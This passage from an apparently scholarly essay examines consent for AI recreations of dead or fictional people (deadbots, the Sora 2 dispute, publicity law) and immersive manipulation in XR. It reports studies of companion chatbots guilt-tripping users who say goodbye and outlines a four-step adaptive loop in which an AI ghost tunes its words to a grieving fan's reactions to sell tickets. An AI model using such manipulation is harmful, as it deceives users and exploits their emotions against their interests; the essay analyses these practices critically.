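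Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that companies retire unused deadbots respectfully, explain the risks before anyone uses one, and allow only adults to use them. They also propose a principle of mutual consent, under which both the person copied and the person meant to talk to the copy should agree. They recommend keeping deadbots off social media, except for those of historical public figures.

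They still reject the outright ban on recreating relatives and friends that they attribute to Öhman and Floridi, partly because a company would struggle to verify what a dead person had wanted. They would have the company prompt users to consider the person's wishes, for example by asking whether the person ever discussed how they wanted to be remembered. That might make Bianca hesitate, but it would do little to stop a stranger who had never met Qiao from making a video of Qiao.

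Existing companies publish little about any of this. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 products, most of them in English, including memorial sites, pet memorials and general voice-cloning tools. For 82, information about consent or authority was missing, vague or generic, and the same number gave poor information about how to object. Fifty-three relied on the uploader's word. Some companies may have better procedures they do not publish, but a relative without an account would have no way of knowing.

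### The dispute over Sora 2

OpenAI faced the same problem on a larger scale when it released Sora 2, an app for making realistic ten-second videos, on 30 September 2025. Living users could control whether others put them in videos, but the app had no such control for the dead. Users soon made clips of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr., including one of King stealing from a grocery store.

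Williams's daughter, Zelda, asked people to stop sending her such videos and wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want". Carlin's daughter said she received emails every day about videos of her father. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025), OpenAI replied that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. The company said it would let the estates of the "recently deceased" opt out but did not say how recent a death had to be.

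In mid-October OpenAI blocked videos of King after his estate complained. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that rights holders would be able to opt in. In a joint statement, OpenAI and the estate agreed that families should ultimately control how others use a likeness. But estates still had to ask for removal, a process that a Hollywood agency executive called "slow and cumbersome", according to The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*.

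The free speech argument reasonably defended satire and historical drama, but it was less persuasive as a reason to make grieving families request a block, since OpenAI could have blocked depictions of the recently dead until their estates agreed.

OpenAI then closed the app. Downloads had fallen 45 percent by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the app's last day and 24 September as the end of developers' access. The closure ended the dispute over Sora but did not settle whether the company or the family should have to act first.

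### The law in California, New York and China

Most American law on the subject comes from the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image, voice and likeness. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 35 states recognised the right by 2020, but states differ on what happens to it after death. In California, a celebrity's heirs hold it for 70 years. A 2024 law there, AB 1836, also requires the rights holder's consent for digital replicas of the dead in films, recordings and similar works, with exceptions for uses such as news, parody and satire.

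New York protects performers and other well-known people for 40 years after death. In December 2025 it strengthened its law to require consent from heirs or executors for commercial uses of a dead person's likeness. Both states therefore let families give consent that, on the strict argument, only the dead could have given. Heirs can also sell the right, so it may protect an estate's income better than a singer's wishes.

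China's Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children or parents sue over damage to that person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy, so Qiao's parents would have had grounds for a claim. Separate rules from 2022 and 2025 govern synthetic media and require it to be labelled. Labels alone would not have addressed his father's complaint that nobody had asked permission.

### When nobody has died

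If Hiroshi X never lived, all three premises of the argument against unconsented copies fail, and these laws would do little to protect him. The company that owns the character can write him any line it likes or license him to somebody else. Disney was ready to license more than 200 of its characters to OpenAI, but the deal fell through when Sora closed.

The people who made the character may still have claims. Wu writes that Chinese law leaves it unclear whether a virtual idol belongs to the actor, to the voice actor, or to neither because they count only as technical participants in motion capture. Someone who had performed Hiroshi's laugh for ten years could reasonably object to software that reproduced it without them. But the company could ask that person for permission, since they would still be alive.

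If a company lets Aiko, the fan, believe that a man has drowned, it deceives her about something that matters a great deal to her. Telling her the truth would end the deception but perhaps not her attachment. Kondo knew that Miku was a character and still lost someone he talked to every day. Shi and DiFranzo make a similar point about mourners, who may know that software generates the replies and return because it fills the place of a parent or partner.

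So a company can owe something to a fan even when it owes nothing to the character. Several of Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's safeguards would still make sense, including a respectful way to retire the character and a clear way for the fan to opt out. Their principle of mutual consent would apply to only one party, Aiko, and the company would still have to ask her.

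## When an immersive story manipulates its player

If a company asked for Aiko's permission, it would have to tell her what the ghost was for, which might spoil the mystery. Plenty of entertainment withholds information from its audience, so secrecy alone does not make the ghost's treatment of her wrong. The worry is immersive manipulation, which means steering a person's beliefs, feelings or choices by controlling what they perceive in XR, in ways that bypass their judgment. Philosophers disagree about what bypassing someone's judgment involves.

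### What counts as manipulation

The philosopher Robert Noggle sorts the main definitions of manipulation into three groups in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason, others think it is a kind of trickery, and others a kind of pressure. Most distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion.

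Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case of bypassing reason if it worked as people imagine, with a message nobody notices making them buy a drink. Noggle points out that this standard is too strict for manipulation, because it would exclude guilt trips and nagging. It would also mean that the ghost does not manipulate Aiko, who spends much of the story questioning him, following clues and working out that he was poisoned. Noggle discusses a version by Massimo Renzo, who argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to reason by making it serve the manipulators' ends. This version suits a detective story better, because whoever planted the clues needed a detective who could follow them.

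On the trickery account, a manipulator gives someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defends a version with a separate standard for each state of mind. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice at hand. Aiko falls short of all three standards. She believes that a man has died, and she devotes herself to solving his murder. She also learns that the demands of fans like her weighed on him, which could make her feel guilty about harm that nobody suffered. Philosophers dispute whether the state of mind must be faulty or need only seem faulty to the manipulator. Aiko's case would count either way, because the ghost's makers would know that nobody had died.

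The pressure account covers influence that makes refusal harder without making it impossible. Noggle's entry quotes an example from medical ethics in which a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, and the patient takes it to keep the relationship friendly. Hiroshi's plea for help puts Aiko in a similar position, since she could walk away only by abandoning someone who had begged her to stay. But the pressure depends on the trick, because she could leave with a clear conscience if she knew he was a character in a play.

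Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both work by inducing a mistake. A person who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgment. Aiko seems to think she ought to help Hiroshi, so her mistake is about the facts.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, so that the person is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. *Online Manipulation* (2019) opens with the example of Facebook letting advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A teenager sees the advertisement without knowing why it arrived just then. Similarly, Aiko hears Hiroshi's plea without knowing who wrote it or what the writer knew about her.

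The usual objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that nagging and peer pressure are manipulative even though everyone can see them. That is a good reason to reject it as a complete definition, but Hiroshi, the ghost, still manipulates Aiko through something hidden. He begs openly, but the begging works only because she does not know what he is.

### Agreeing to be fooled

Noggle thinks that playing on people's feelings in a drama, or misleading an opponent in a game, may not be wrong at all. In other cases, manipulation is wrong to some degree but prevents something worse. The difference affects whether the manipulator should have looked for an alternative. A playwright has no reason to look for a less moving way to kill the heroine, but someone who manipulates a friend out of danger should have been honest instead if that would have worked.

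A guest who books a murder-mystery weekend wants the hotel staff to lie to her. She needs to know that nobody has really died, but not who did it or which other guests are actors. If Aiko had booked something similar, Hiroshi's false death would have been part of what she asked for.

Aiko would need to know more than the hotel guest, though, because XR equipment can record how she reacts. Theatre audiences accept that a playwright wants them to cry, but they haven't agreed to let the theatre record which line made each of them cry and use that to sell them something. Aiko would need to know what the company recorded, what it did with the recordings and how she could stop. If the company was also using the investigation to find out whether she would make a good employee, it should have asked her about that separately.

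Aiko would also have to agree before the deception starts. In the fullest outline of the plot, Hiroshi's voice begs for help at the séance, before she meets his ghost. If the company staged that plea without telling her, her later choice to summon him was based on a deception. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation can make a patient's consent invalid, and the same reasoning applies to a fan.

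Agreement given long beforehand would be weak for a different reason. If Aiko had ticked a box when she joined a fan club three years earlier, she would hardly think of it when a dead man spoke to her through a medium. Someone absorbed in a film can remember at any moment that it is a film, and a player in XR needs to be able to do the same. Otherwise she experiences the fiction she agreed to as a real emergency.

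### A lie told for love

Another story in Lee and Chen's book raises the question of whether a good purpose can justify such a lie. Codeluppi (2024), in *Pandemic Emotions*, summarises "Contactless Love", in which COVID-19 still circulates in 2041. The disease killed Chen Nan's grandparents when she was a child, and she is now so afraid of infection that she has not left home for three years and has robots run her errands. Her Brazilian boyfriend, García, has waited two years to meet her and flies to China without her consent. When he lands in Shanghai, he pretends to be in hospital with complications of COVID-19.

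The lie gets her out of the house. The hospital and many other places require a chip under the skin, which she doesn't have, so she obtains a fake one and sets off a building's alarm. She gets a notification that García is deteriorating. After she learns the truth, she calls him a bastard and accuses him of treating her fear "like a game". In the Chinese text that Codeluppi prints beside the English, she also asks why he lied to her and says that she hates him, but the published translation of the passage omits both.

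García does Chen Nan some good, since by the last part of the story she is ready to hug him, though in two layers of protective clothing. But few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend is probably right to do it, though an honest method would have been better. Chen Nan had made no decision that García was helping her keep. He decided for her that she should go outside, and she had to cross a city in terror.

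The ghost's makers would have a weaker defence than García, who loved the woman he deceived and had to face her afterwards. Aiko apparently ends the story more confident and with an offer of creative work, which is a real benefit if she wants it. But a company that gained a talented employee from her grief would find it harder than García to claim that it had acted for her sake.

### Rosenberg's feedback loop

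García told one big lie, but an AI ghost could tell many small ones and learn from the reaction to each. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) compares this method to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and turns the heater on or off until the room reaches the temperature the homeowner set. In Rosenberg's version, the person is the room, a sponsor's goal is the target temperature, and generative AI acts as the thermostat by changing what the person sees and hears.

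In his own example, a customer in a coffeehouse is wearing AR glasses. When he looks away, the system adds a realistic couple to the next table. They make small talk until the glasses detect that he is listening, and then they start to praise their new car. He thinks he is eavesdropping, but the system is using his attention to steer the conversation. If he listens more closely when the couple mention the engine, they talk about performance, and if his attention falls when they mention the sound system, they drop the subject.

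Now suppose that a company wants a grieving fan to buy a ticket to a memorial concert, and that her dead idol appears in her headset. The loop could run as follows:

1. The ghost says that he was often lonely after shows. The headset records that the fan keeps looking at his face, breathes more slowly and steps closer.
2. An AI model compares this with her earlier visits and estimates that she is sad and attentive.
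3. The ghost stops talking about his manager, lowers his voice and says that one song always made him feel less alone.
4. The headset measures her again. If she is still close, the ghost mentions that people will sing the song at the concert. If she has turned away, he goes back to the mystery, and the program tries a different approach next time.

The estimate in the second step could be wrong. For example, the song might have reminded her of her grandmother. The program can still succeed without identifying the cause of her reaction, because it keeps the lines that move her closer to buying a ticket and discards the rest.

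Rosenberg lists several ways in which the contest is unequal. The system may have data on the fan's tastes and history and can analyze her facial expressions, while she knows nothing true about the character, whose expressions are invented. The system also keeps a record of which tactics worked on her, even if it changes the character and she thinks she is meeting somebody new. Rosenberg also worries about virtual salespeople whose faces subtly include some of the customer's own features, because research suggests that people trust such faces more. Hiroshi would not need this technique, since Aiko has trusted him for most of her life.

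Immersion matters to Rosenberg because he thinks people can come to treat virtual objects as part of the room they are in. This requires what they see, hear and touch to agree. In research on an AR system that the US Air Force developed in the early 1990s, a delay of only 70 milliseconds between the senses could spoil the effect. The picture can be poor, though. Furniture in a dark room seems as real as furniture in a bright one, but it would stop seeming real if your leg passed through it. A ghost should be one of the easier characters to make convincing, because nobody expects to see it clearly or to touch it.

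### What the experiments measured

In this chapter, Rosenberg argues that the loop is feasible but does not test it on anybody. Other researchers have tested some of its parts, starting with data collection. For *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* (2022), Nair and colleagues had 50 people play an escape-room game on consumer VR devices. The researchers had secretly designed the game to collect personal information, including biometric and demographic details. They inferred most of the attributes they sought with moderate to high accuracy, and a handful of these was enough to identify a player uniquely. *Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (2022) gives the total as more than 25 private data points, including the player's location and the size of their room.

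A year later, in the same line of research, *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (2023) found significant privacy risks in the head and hand movements that ordinary VR applications already collect. A company could therefore learn a good deal about Aiko from a harmless concert app before it built a ghost.

*Going Incognito in the Metaverse* also proposes a defence based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that any one reading reveals little. A number called ε sets the strength of the protection. For any two true values, the chance of a given noisy reading can differ by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, a reading is at most about 11 percent more likely for a tall player than for a short one. The method defeated known attacks in the researchers' tests. It would do less against Rosenberg's loop, because a ghost can learn from whether Aiko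 stays or leaves without data on her height.

These privacy studies concern fairly stable facts about a person. The loop must also estimate passing feelings and then change what the person does, and an escape room that records a player's measurements does neither.

Companion apps provide evidence about the attempt to change behaviour. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. A GPT model played the user. After four replies from the app, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and kept the next reply. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and two people sorted them into six kinds of emotional manipulation. In one kind, the chatbot implies that the user is hurting it by leaving. In others, it presses the user to answer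 more questions or carries on as if nobody had said goodbye.

Most of this is pressure, but a chatbot that claims to be hurt is also tricking the user if it has no feelings to hurt. Hiroshi's plea is a more dramatic version of the same thing. Because software played the user, this test shows what the apps produce but not how many people would have stayed. It also used text, without headsets, so a persona can try these tactics without immersion.

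The privacy studies and the farewell test don't isolate the effect of immersion. Researchers could test it by showing some fans a ghost in a headset and others the same ghost on a flat screen. In each group, the ghost would adapt to the reactions of half the fans and follow a fixed script with the rest. The researchers would then compare what the fans believed and bought that day and a month later. If the adaptive ghost influenced fans as much on a screen as in a headset, Rosenberg would be right about the loop but would have overstated the importance of the glasses.

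### How worried should a player be?

Subliminal advertising is almost certainly less effective than its popular reputation suggests, and Noggle's entry cites Michael Phillips, who gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 that critics vastly overestimate the power of advertising in general. Rosenberg's warning that the loop could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed may also be exaggerated. The ghost might sell only a few more tickets, and a fan it persuaded might change her mind on the way home.

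Rosenberg could answer that the loop allows many attempts. If a fan ignores the concert on Monday, the program can use her response to adjust its approach on Tuesday, and even a small effect can be worth a lot of money across a million fans. But repetition could also annoy her, and his chapter does not measure whether the annoyance would outweigh the added persuasion.

A player may also know that she is in a game, but Rosenberg gives a reason to doubt that this would protect her completely. When he sits in a car wash, he often feels his car move even though he knows that it is parked and the rollers are moving. That feeling would not necessarily make him try to steer, however. A fan who knows that Hiroshi is fictional should be able to avoid false beliefs about his death, but she may still find it hard to leave when he asks her to stay.

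The philosopher Sarah Buss raises a more basic doubt, which Noggle discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Aiko does choose to investigate, but a choice based on false information can defeat its own purpose. Aiko wants to find out what happened to a man and perhaps to get him justice, which she can't do by investigating because the man never existed.

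Rosenberg wants regulators to ban loops that optimise persuasion in real time, limit the tracking of emotions and stop companies from keeping behavioural data. Virtual salespeople would have to look different from real people and name their sponsors. He also suggests making virtual products glow or shimmer so that people can tell them from real ones. This would work for a handbag, but it would make Hiroshi look more like a ghost. A sponsor's name would help Aiko more, because she would at least know that somebody was paying for him to appear.

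### Whose aim the ghost serves

So far the operator has wanted something definite, such as a ticket sale, but a persona could also become manipulative without anyone choosing that. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a chosen behaviour, such as time spent on a platform. It might end up using guilt trips because they work. Its makers would have chosen the goal of longer visits but not the method, which they perhaps wouldn't even notice. A persona might also come to pursue a goal of its own that its makers neither set nor wanted.

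Philosophers disagree over whether an algorithm can manipulate people if nobody meant it to. Some require intent, while others allow that machines can manipulate in a looser sense. Michael Klenk argues that influencing people without caring whether the influence gives them good reasons can be manipulation. His view seems the most useful for companion apps, since the coders in the farewell test could see that a reply was manipulative but not whether a company had planned it. A company that rewards its software for keeping people online, and never checks how the software does it, is responsible for the results.

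"My Haunting Idol" seems to be about a persona that serves its operator. The published accounts describe businesses that profit from the ghost, and none describes him escaping his makers' control or wanting something they do not. The plea, the clues and the murder look more like a written story than the by-product of an algorithm designed to keep a fan online.

Aiko is probably manipulated. She believes an invented death is real and acts on that belief, which does her some harm. Hernandez treats the truth about Hiroshi as the story's twist, which suggests that nobody told Aiko at the start. The trickery and hidden-influence accounts of manipulation both fit that reading, and the pressure account fits the plea. This conclusion would change if Aiko had knowingly signed up for a mystery about a fictional singer. Published descriptions of the story neither mention this nor rule it out. In that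 case the false death would be a legitimate part of the mystery, and she could object only to any use of her reactions that she had not agreed to.
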